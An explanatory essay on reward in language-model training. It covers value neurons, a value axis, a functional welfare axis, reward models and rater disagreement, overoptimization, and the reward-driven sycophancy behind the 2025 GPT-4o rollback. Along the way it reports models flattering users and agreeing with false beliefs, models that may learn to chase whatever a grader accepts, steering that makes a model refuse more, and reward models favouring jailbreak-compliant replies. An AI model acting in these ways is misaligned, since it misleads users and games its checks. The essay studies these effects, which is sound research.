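In the update formula, the score only changes the size and sign of a multiplier. The network does not receive it as an input. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner explained the consequence in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so nobody should assume that a trained agent pursues reward, or even represents it.

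Suppose a model earns reward for correct answers. One version of it might check its arithmetic, another might imitate textbook solutions, and a third might look for whatever the grader accepts. If all three get the same scores, reward strengthens all three habits, and the scores alone do not show which one the model has. Turner accepts that a model could come to aim at reward, but argues that training by reward is not enough to show that it does.

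Reward during training may therefore be more like natural selection, as Sotala describes it, than like pleasure or guilt. A guilty person can notice the guilt, wonder whether it is deserved and look for its source, as the students did when they attributed their mood to the room. A training score changes a model's weights without giving the model anything to examine in this way.

### How a policy could contain value

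One reply is that a good policy must already contain information about value. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an idealized agent that picks better actions more often but keeps some randomness. For this agent,

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s, Q is the value of that action, V is the value of the situation, and the temperature τ sets how random the choices are. Suppose two possible actions have values of 0.9 and 0.7, and τ is 0.1. The agent chooses the better action 88 percent of the time and the worse one 12 percent. In this formula, V is about 0.91, and anyone who knew V and τ could calculate the two action values from the probabilities.

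Without V, the probabilities show which step is better and by how much, but not whether things are going well or badly overall, which is what a feeling of dread concerns. If the two steps were worth 0.3 and 0.1, the agent would still choose them 88 and 12 percent of the time. *VIMPO* (2026), a training method without a critic, gets around this limit by taking the value at the start from a group of attempts and setting the value at the end to zero.

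Xu and colleagues offer the equation as motivation, not proof, because language models are not ideal agents. Experiments would have to test whether a real model represents the overall level.

### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues define value as the probability that a model will reach a correct answer if it continues from its current point. They looked for this quantity in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They call each position in these lists a neuron.

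For a given layer, the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict value from the hidden state. The probe learned by the temporal-difference rule, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least, and checked how well it still predicted success before the model had written any of its answer. Its predictions barely worsened even with less than 1 percent of the neurons left. The researchers call these remaining neurons value neurons. They found them in several models and on tests of math, science, coding and following instructions, and the same neurons tended to recur across tests.

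The predictions were useful but far from exact. They were scored on how well they ranked questions the model would get right above those it would get wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two tests, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. In the smallest model, question length did better than value neurons on both tests, so part of the signal before an answer may be a rough estimate of difficulty. By the end of an answer, value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

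To measure prediction errors, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs. At every break, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If 4 in 10 completions succeeded before a paragraph and 9 in 10 after it, the paragraph's prediction error was 0.5, ignoring discounting. They trained a second probe to predict the errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, and again a small set of neurons, which they named dopamine neurons, was enough. In one example, a neuron's activity peaked when the model found a key logical step, and in another it dipped when the reasoning went wrong.

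The probe for prediction errors also improved the models' answers. The researchers had three models write four candidate paragraphs at each step and kept the one that the probe rated highest. Average accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, was 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for picking candidates at random and 67.3 percent for the best of the other methods. The probe's output therefore contains usable information about which step is better. But the researchers built the selection procedure, so the result does not show that the models use this information when they write on their own.

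To test that directly, the researchers set 1 percent of the neurons in one layer to zero in a model that scored 75.2 percent on MATH500. They compared value neurons with four controls: random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, neurons with the largest weights, and neurons chosen by Wanda, an existing method for finding the important parts of a network.

| Layer silenced | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
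|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.6 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 61.6 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

The model's performance clearly depends on the value neurons, but it is less clear that this is because they represent value. An accuracy of 1.2 percent could mean that the model no longer tracked whether its reasoning was working, or that it no longer wrote sensible text.

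Xu and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by silencing the value neurons in layer 2 and testing other abilities. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on grade-school math and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on science questions. It hardly changed on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6 to 46.2 percent and from 27.2 to 24.2 percent. This is evidence against general damage, although such damage could also affect recall less, since a factual answer may take only a few words and a small error can grow over a long calculation. The researchers also found that silencing value neurons in early layers made the dopamine neurons in later layers stop tracking prediction errors.

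The researchers call the silencing results preliminary. Training the probe on different answers might change which neurons are selected. Value neurons might also overlap with the few positions in the hidden state that hold unusually large numbers, which a network may need for many purposes. Silencing Wanda's neurons in layer 3 caused a 27-point drop, which shows that losing neurons other than value neurons can also do serious harm to a model's performance.

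Silencing value neurons ruined the model's test scores, but Elliot kept his ability to do well on tests. These neurons may therefore be closer to the machinery of reasoning than to the feelings he lost.

Value in these experiments also means only correctness, so a correct answer about how to cheat a customer would count as much as a correct answer about how to help one. If value neurons do represent value, they meet the conditions of being available at the time of choice and applying to new problems, but nothing in the reward would make them respond to harm.

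### Being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a representation of value in a language model without training a model on reward. They used Claude to write 300 conversations in which a player must rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They fed these conversations to the language model Qwen3-8B and took a paragraph written after the player discovered the rule. They then subtracted the model's average activity before the rule-satisfying word from its activity after it. The result is a direction in the model's hidden state, which they call the value axis.

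The axis also worked far outside this game. On competition math problems, activity along it was higher when the model would say its answer was correct, and it dropped just before phrases such as "Wait" or "Actually," where the model changed course. Adding the direction to the model's hidden state also steered its behavior. Steering up made the model stick with its approach and write code with fewer comments, while steering down made it go back and reconsider. This signal is present while the model works and changes what it does, unlike a discarded critic.

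Training could attach the signal to irrelevant things. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit," over others in a list. The preferred word then had the highest value in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. When the researchers told such models to use the preferred word to name parts of a program, the models explained their code less, as if the word had made them more confident in the program. The sad students who rated their lives poorly similarly mistook the source of a signal.

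The axis seems to track confidence rather than desirability. Raising the value of an option in the user's message did not make the model choose that option more often. Jiang and colleagues also found low values for politically sensitive questions such as "is Taiwan China?", a pattern the model did not show before its later training. These low values may reflect a low estimate of its chance of giving a good answer rather than anything like unease. The researchers caution that they studied mainly one small model and that other ways of building the axis might give different results.

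### The functional welfare axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reward to train models in a maze of emoji chosen to have no good or bad associations. On each turn, the model read which emoji lay in each direction and answered with a compass letter. One emoji brought a reward, one a punishment, and the third marked ordinary path. In *functional wellbeing*, an outside replication on the AI platform Hugging Face, the amounts were +20 for the reward, −10 for the punishment and −0.1 per step.

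After training, the researchers averaged the model's activity on runs that ended at the punished emoji and subtracted the average for other runs. They did the same for the rewarded emoji. The two resulting directions were nearly opposite, so they formed roughly a single axis. Adding the punishment direction to the model's hidden state on unrelated tasks made it describe itself more negatively, doubt its answers, refuse more requests and fall into loops of correcting itself. Adding the reward direction had the opposite effects. On math questions, the model's position along this axis also tracked whether it had succeeded.

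Steering also worked on models that had never seen the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that the scale existed before maze training and that the training connected the emoji to it. They call the scale an axis of functional welfare, meaning an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals, and make no claim about experience. Most of the effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of correct moves and receives no reward. This fits Turner's argument, because a direction that appears without reward is unlikely to be a perception of reward.

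In the replication, the link seemed to depend on learning the task. The replication compared the two directions on a scale from 1 (identical) to −1 (exactly opposite). A 14-billion-parameter model that mastered the maze went from +0.15 early in training to −0.86. A Llama model that failed to master the maze scored +0.09. The comparison is still in progress and covers three models, so the difference could also come from the type of model.

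Even if the axis is real, it may combine recognizing failure with reacting badly to it. The commentary *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* distinguishes the two. A person can see that a proof has failed without despairing, but pushing a model up this axis might make it react more calmly only by making failure look like success.

### Is it valence?

The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, concludes that the evidence does not yet establish that Han's axis and similar findings amount to functional valence. A state has functional valence if it does what pleasant or unpleasant states do, whether or not anyone consciously feels it.

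Han's axis meets what Williams calls the thin criteria. It has a positive and a negative end, and its activity comes in degrees and changes as events unfold. It also responds when no one has asked the model how it is doing. But a preference, a judgment that something is valuable, or a belief that a task is going well could also meet these criteria. A calm chess player can follow the state of a game closely with little pleasure or displeasure, and people often grow more anxious as they get closer to what they want.

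Valence also motivates behavior. Pleasure makes an animal seek more of what caused it, and pain makes it stop or escape. Negative words and self-correction are weaker evidence of valence because they don't show that a model is trying to get more or less of anything. A study by Ren and colleagues, which Williams discusses, comes closer to showing this. The researchers gave models a way to end conversations, and the models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversations they said made them less happy. But a learned judgment that a topic is inappropriate could produce both the reported unhappiness and the exits.

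He proposes a painkiller test to tell these apart. A model would choose among buttons that directly raise, lower or leave unchanged its activity along the supposed valence axis, without knowing at first what each one does. If the axis works like valence, the model should return to the button that raises this activity, especially after starting from a low state, just as people take aspirin to relieve pain even when the injury stays the same.

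Many theorists also think valence serves as a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare food, rest and safety. Such a scale could be used to learn from outcomes or to choose between options. On learning, Williams notes that the reward in Han's maze came from outside the model and changed its weights directly, with no need for an internal state in between. On choosing, Han and colleagues did not look for a separate value for each option. The backtracking could be a simple choice between carrying on and trying something else, but they measured it on math problems, not in the maze, where tiles became punishing once a model had visited them.

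The strongest evidence that a model uses an internal value scale to make choices comes from Gilg and colleagues, whose work Williams describes. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked which tasks it preferred, and pushing activity along that direction could make the model pick a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the effect of pushing along it did not hold in a larger model from a different family.

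It is easier to test whether the axis can drive learning, and Williams describes an experiment. A model that has never seen the maze would explore it without reward or written feedback. After each move, experimenters would briefly push the model's activity up the axis for a good tile and down for a bad one. If the model kept choosing good tiles after the pushes stopped, the axis would be playing a role similar to that of dopamine bursts in the mice that turned a wheel. Swapping the directions of the pushes should then reverse the preference.

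Moods also affect how people interpret ambiguous events, and researchers use this effect to study mood in animals, which cannot describe how they feel. An animal in a bad mood is more likely to treat an unclear cue as a warning. Williams suggests steering a model along the axis and giving it ambiguous sentences to interpret. Experimenters would still have to rule out role-play, since the text that models learn from often describes gloomy people making gloomy judgments.

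The last criterion is that a person's pleasures and pains belong to that person, which differs from noticing that someone else is happy. Han found a single axis, whereas Anthropic researchers found separate directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model used the same directions for its own character, the user and people in stories. Williams suggests checking whether Han's axis also responds when a model only watches someone else succeed or fail at a task. If it does, that would be evidence against reading the axis as the model's own valence. It would also be the first sign that the axis registers how things go for others. Sympathy requires this, but it also requires that others' success or failure affect what the model does.

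## Reward models as records of human approval

The value neurons and the welfare axis mostly tracked whether a model was succeeding at its task, regardless of whom the task helped or harmed. A reward model instead learns from people's reactions, in the form of raters' choices between two replies to the same prompt. Raters can object to cruelty or unfairness, so this is the training signal most likely to carry moral judgments.

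### From choices to scores

Like a critic, a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model and outputs one number. To connect this score with raters' choices, engineers use the Bradley-Terry formula, which began as a way of matching players in games, according to Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies,

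P(a rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between the responses' scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent. The higher-scoring response has a 73 percent chance of being preferred if the gap is 1, and a 95 percent chance if the gap is 3.

Training adjusts the gap between the two texts' scores after each comparison. If the formula gives A a probability of p, the gap grows in proportion to 1 − p when the rater chooses A and shrinks in proportion to p when the rater chooses B. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as 0, each adjustment is proportional to the outcome minus the expected outcome, p. A reward model therefore learns from prediction errors, but the outcome it learns to predict is a person's choice between two texts.

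A rater may weigh accuracy, safety, politeness and clarity, but the training data record only which reply the rater chose, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They trained ten language models on a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model reached 0.74 at telling chosen replies from rejected ones. The best reached 0.84 after the researchers added four simple measurements, including the length of the reply and whether it refused the request.

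### Mild preferences and strong objections

Suppose 100 raters compare two jokes for a colleague's farewell party. Joke A mocks the colleague's stammer, and joke B is harmless. Sixty raters mildly prefer A because it is funnier, and forty are appalled by it. Training stops changing the gap between the jokes' rewards when the upward and downward pushes on it balance. This happens when 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.4 × p, where p is the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A. So p is 0.6, and the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 in A's favor.

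The gap would be the same if the forty had merely found A too long, because it doesn't reflect why they objected or how strongly. If the sixty thought A was 1 point better than B and the forty thought it 10 points worse, the average opinion would be 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, strongly against A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users a little but may greatly harm the students who need the grant.

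They also proved that when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record, the fitted scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average chance that a rater prefers it to another reply. With only two replies, the majority's choice wins, but adding a third can change the result. Suppose joke C is dull, so that the sixty rank the jokes A, B, C and the forty rank them B, C, A.

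| Joke | Raters who prefer it to each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The harmless joke now scores highest, although nobody has changed their mind. The score partly reflects how strongly the forty feel, but only because they prefer even a dull joke to the cruel one. How much it reflects this depends on which replies the engineers happen to compare. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the sixty pretended to prefer the dull joke to the harmless one, the harmless joke would fall to 40 percent and the cruel one would win again.

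Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of scores for each reply, much as distributional reinforcement learning keeps optimistic and pessimistic estimates of a reward. A wide spread shows that raters disagreed. In Anthropic's data, some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the method detected this split without data on which criterion each rater had used. Lowering the scores of replies with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favor replies that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety training.

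Another remedy is to ask raters how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, note that raters would almost always choose a reply over the same reply with a spelling error, and accurate health information over dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives these two improvements the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method based only on choices can always find the model people would most prefer, because improving some replies makes others worse and the choices don't show which improvements matter more.

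They then collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much a labeler would pay to get the better reply instead of the worse one. Naming an amount took labelers only 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a reply. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since the test used the same kind of number as the training. The payments were also hypothetical, and the amounts measure how much the labeler cares, which may differ from how much the reply matters to the person it affects.

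*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) studies a simpler option than money, a scale with more than two choices. If a mild preference for joke A counted as 0.6 and outright rejection as 0, the average would be 0.36. The fitted gap would be ln(0.36/0.64), or about 0.58 in favor of the harmless joke.

Sun and Shen defend the ordinary method by arguing that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, so the sizes of the gaps don't matter. That works if everyone agrees on the ranking, but in the joke example the ranking depends on whether strength of feeling counts. The sizes also matter when one model has to improve on many prompts and can't improve on all of them.

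### Scoring every one-word reply

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied what reward models have learned to approve of. They gave ten open models, nine of them from the top twenty on a public leaderboard, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a reply. The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2.

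Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love," followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope." The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also scoring high. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful replies had more influence on the Gemma-based model, and training for helpful replies had more on the Llama-based one.

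The comparison of the models with people used data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. More than 12,000 users had made 1.8 million comparisons of over 7,000 items. On average, two reward models ranked about 78 percent of pairs in the same order, while a reward model and the website's users agreed on about 65 percent. Chance would give 50 percent. Users ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it around 320th on average and tended to prefer items such as "Unconditional love."

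The wording of the question also affected the scores. When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five models showed the reversal individually. Many tokens scored badly as answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends," scored well on both, so the scores for "worst" were not simply the scores for "best" reversed.

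People show a similar effect. Given a choice between a plain vacation and one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks, they tend to pick the second both when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel. Raters normally say which reply is better, not which is worse, so Christian and colleagues suspect that reward models end up less sensitive to differences among bad replies. EloEverything users ranked the Holocaust last of everything, but most of the models placed it substantially higher. An aversion that barely distinguishes bad outcomes from terrible ones would be a poor guide in the cases where it matters most.

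Some of the low scores are troubling. The website's users ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the term's average rank across the models was 6,591. In the Llama-based model that ranked "freedom" first, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score of any token. The researchers suspect that such words often appear in replies that raters rejected, for instance because the replies were insulting, and that the models learned to give the words themselves low scores.

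If so, this is the paymaster mistake in a reward model, with blame in place of affection. A person who is angry about a slur is usually angry with whoever used it, because the appraisal behind anger identifies someone at fault. A score doesn't record who is at fault, and training can lower it for any word that regularly appears in rejected replies, including the name of the insulted group. But this explanation is untested, and the website's users are not a representative sample. A one-word reply about a group of people is also an odd thing to score, and the same word might score well in a history lesson.

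### Values from the base model

A reward model also carries over values from the language model it started as. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this on the same ten reward models with 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used a dictionary compiled by psychologists, with words about agency, such as "success" and "freedom," and communion, such as "love" and "family."

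For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. A second dictionary showed differences in moral vocabulary. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

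The researchers found the same split between agency and communion in the language models themselves. They measured how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to answer with each word, and the split was already there in versions trained only to predict text. They also compared models of many sizes that had been further trained to follow instructions. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, Llama leaned toward "freedom" and Gemma toward "love," and the difference tended to grow with model size.

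To rule out other causes, they trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and comparisons. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. More data reduced the gap, and in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took about 100,000 to remove most of it. But a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, perhaps because the training method deliberately preserved features of the original models.

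The controlled training is strong evidence that a reward model's score combines what the raters approved of with what the base model absorbed from its training text, although the researchers have not shown how this inheritance works and most of their evidence comes from one-word answers. A simple stored value with a learning rate of 0.5 would keep almost nothing of its starting point, which would count for less than a thousandth of the total after ten outcomes. The difference probably arises because raters choose between whole replies to ordinary requests, and those choices seldom bear on questions such as whether love matters more than freedom. On questions that the choices don't settle, the network may keep the leanings it had.

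### Optimizing against the score

A policy that trains on a reward model searches for high-scoring replies, including kinds that no rater ever compared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as this search intensifies. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold standard" instead. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized policies against a small model's score and checked the results with the gold-standard model.

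The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n replies and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks when d is α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, picking the best of 6 replies raises the gold score by about 0.75, and picking the best of about 150 raises it by 1. Picking the best of 22,000 raises it by only 0.75, so the extra search made the replies worse. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of similar shape with a different formula.

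Random error in the score explains part of this. If half of the variation in scores is error, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. But in this simple model a higher score still means a better reply on average, so the gold score should never fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must not fit this model, or that something else was going wrong as well. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

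*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how much extra data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain possible before over-optimization grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root is only 40 percent larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

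The formula explained 99 percent of the variation in results for the smallest reward models, though the plain logarithm did nearly as well. The pattern also held after the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. They explain it by comparing optimization to picking the best of many random draws, where each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. They have not yet tested the pattern with human raters or with full training of a policy. If it holds, fixing the problem by collecting more data would be expensive, and engineers should limit how far a policy moves according to how much data its reward model was trained on.

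Human feelings can similarly work well in familiar situations and mislead in new ones, which is Greene's complaint about moral intuitions. But people rarely search thousands of options for the one that feels best, whereas a training run does something close to that.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with a user when the user is wrong. It often gets worse after training on human preferences, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out why. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a policy on a reward model.) In theory, this training changes the probability of each reply according to

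new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is now the strength of the optimization. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that agrees over one that corrects it. The agreeing reply then scores 0.41 higher, as the cruel joke did, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5.

| Strength of optimization (β) | Chance of agreeing with the false belief |
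|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training has turned a slight preference among raters into nearly uniform behavior in the model, even though 40 percent of them wanted the correction and perhaps none wanted a model that agrees with everyone. The effect is weaker if the original model almost never agreed with the false belief, because training then has little to amplify.

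Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Picking the best of more and more replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. So optimization amplifies a leaning already present in the reward model, and it makes the policy more honest when the reward model favors corrections.

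Raters may favor agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem of shared mistakes is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they have not tested this. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters favored replies matching the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

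Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the example, the right penalty is 0.41, just enough to cancel the gap. This method requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, which is hard to build when users only hint at what they think. Researchers had already shown that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy in best-of-n sampling, but Shapira and colleagues have not measured whether their version preserves the other benefits of training.

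Training a model on users' immediate approval can contribute to sycophancy. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had been flattering users and also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

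An angry user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that shares the anger, then regret the quarrel that follows. A friend who had encouraged the quarrel might feel guilty on hearing how it went, but a thumbs-up given before the quarrel doesn't indicate that the model's reply was a mistake.

### Second-hand feeling

The main weakness of the comparison between reward models and moral emotions is that reward models lack information about consequences. The child who shoved others learned from their crying. A rater compares two replies before anyone has acted on either, and the student who never heard about the Pell Grant does not appear in the data. The system learns from a score that summarizes other people's reactions to texts, without experiencing what its replies led to. Li and colleagues add that averaging many raters' preferences produces the same "helpful assistant" manner everywhere, and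 that the scores preserve the emotional norms of the period when the raters worked.

A defender of the comparison can reply that people also learn much of their moral feeling from others. Cushman's account of the footbridge case relies on such learning, and the child who was only scolded for shoving learned from disapproval alone. If learning from others disqualified a signal from playing the role of a moral emotion, many human aversions would not qualify either.

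This is a good reply to the charge that the score comes from other people, but it doesn't restore what the score leaves out. A child who heard the joke about the stammer at the party would see sixty people smile and forty look horrified. The child could also ask one of the forty what was wrong and learn that the colleague had been mocked for the stammer since school. The reward model's data contain only sixty choices of A and forty of B. Engineers can recover some of the missing information by recording how strong each preference is or by scoring several qualities separately, but most comparisons include neither. The child may also repeat the joke and see the colleague's reaction, whereas a policy in training receives only another score.

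The base model may be the closer match for feelings absorbed from others, since it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain what appalled them and why. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested what four base models had learned about morality before any preference training. They gave the models everyday claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice," without the correct answers. An algorithm then searched for the set of true and false labels that contradicted one another least and that the model could best predict from one another.

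The labels matched crowd workers' judgments at least 81 percent of the time in all four models, more often than the chat versions of the same models did when asked directly. The researchers also checked whether the models would affirm human rights for 213 social groups. The base models failed in 12 percent of cases when asked directly, the chat versions in 10 percent, and the search method in 4 percent. So the chat models' further training had removed few of these errors, although the base models already contained the information needed to avoid most of them.

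A model that agrees with crowd workers about which acts are rude or unfair has a kind of moral knowledge, but the search had to draw it out, and it may have little influence on the model's ordinary replies. Elliot also gave good answers to moral dilemmas but could not keep his life in order.

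## What guilt, anger and compassion report that one score does not

Raters who reject a cruel reply may be angry at the cruelty or sorry for the person it would hurt, but a reward model learns the same thing from either rejection. Anger and pity differ in more than strength, and psychologists explain such differences by how people appraise events.

### Appraisal

In *Appraisal theories of emotion*, Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues describe appraisal as detecting what an event means for a person's well-being, which includes everything the person cares about. In most appraisal theories, a person evaluates whether the event matters to their goals, whether it helps or hinders those goals, how certain it is, who or what caused it, and whether they can do anything about it. For example, a woman who can't sleep may see her neighbor as the cause and not know whether she can change the situation. If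 she saw a different cause, she would feel a different emotion. Moors and colleagues note that babies show only general distress until they can perceive who caused something, after which the distress separates into sadness and anger.

A reward score covers only one of these questions, how far the event helped or hindered. Ellsworth and Smith (1988), in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, tested how much the others matter. In an earlier study of 15 emotions, they had found that pleasantness explained the largest share of the differences overall but did little to distinguish unpleasant emotions from one another, and that the cause of the event distinguished these best.

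They then asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience. Some had to recall a time when they felt responsible for what was happening or in control of it, and others a time when someone else was responsible or in control. The memories included wrecking their parents' car and lying about qualifications to get a job. The students rated how they had felt on a scale from 1 to 9.

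| Emotion | Own doing | Someone else's doing |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 5.00 | 2.97 |
| Anger | 4.51 | 5.80 |

The two kinds of event did not differ significantly in how unpleasant they were, so a signal of unpleasantness alone could not have shown which students felt more guilt and which felt more anger.

However, students who had caused the event themselves reported nearly as much anger as guilt, and most students reported a blend of feelings. They were also describing memories, and they rated the causes before their emotions, which may have made the two sets of ratings agree more closely. Ellsworth and Smith had also expected uncertainty to bring fear, and a wish to put the event out of mind to bring boredom or disgust, but they found neither effect. The evidence is therefore good for the appraisal of who caused an event and weaker for the rest of the theory.

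Causing something is different from being responsible for it. *Anger Elicitation in Tonga and Germany* gives the example of a girl who slips and drops a glass. People may see her as the cause without holding her responsible, in which case they react much as if circumstances had broken the glass.

### Two broken promises

Suppose Ana promises to help Ben move house and doesn't turn up. In another case, Ben breaks the same promise to Ana. Suppose both cases are equally bad for Ana and each scores −5. Two more cases can have the same score.

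| What happened | Who did it | Who lost out | Ana's likely emotion | What the emotion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana broke a promise to Ben | Ana | Ben | Guilt | Apologizing and offering another day |
| Ben broke a promise to Ana | Ben | Ana | Anger | Asking for an explanation and better treatment |
| A storm closed the road | Nobody | Ana | Disappointment | Making another plan |
| Carl broke a promise to Ben | Carl | Ben | Compassion for Ben, indignation at Carl | Helping Ben, criticizing Carl |

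For a model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.5, a score of −5 moves a stored value from 0 to −2.5 in every row. In the first case, the value is for skipping Ben's move, so Ana becomes less likely to let him down again. In the second, it is for relying on Ben, so she becomes less likely to ask him for help. Both lessons may be sensible, but the update doesn't prompt Ana to apologize to Ben or ask him why he didn't come. It makes an action less likely, while guilt and anger also make a person ready to respond to what has already happened.

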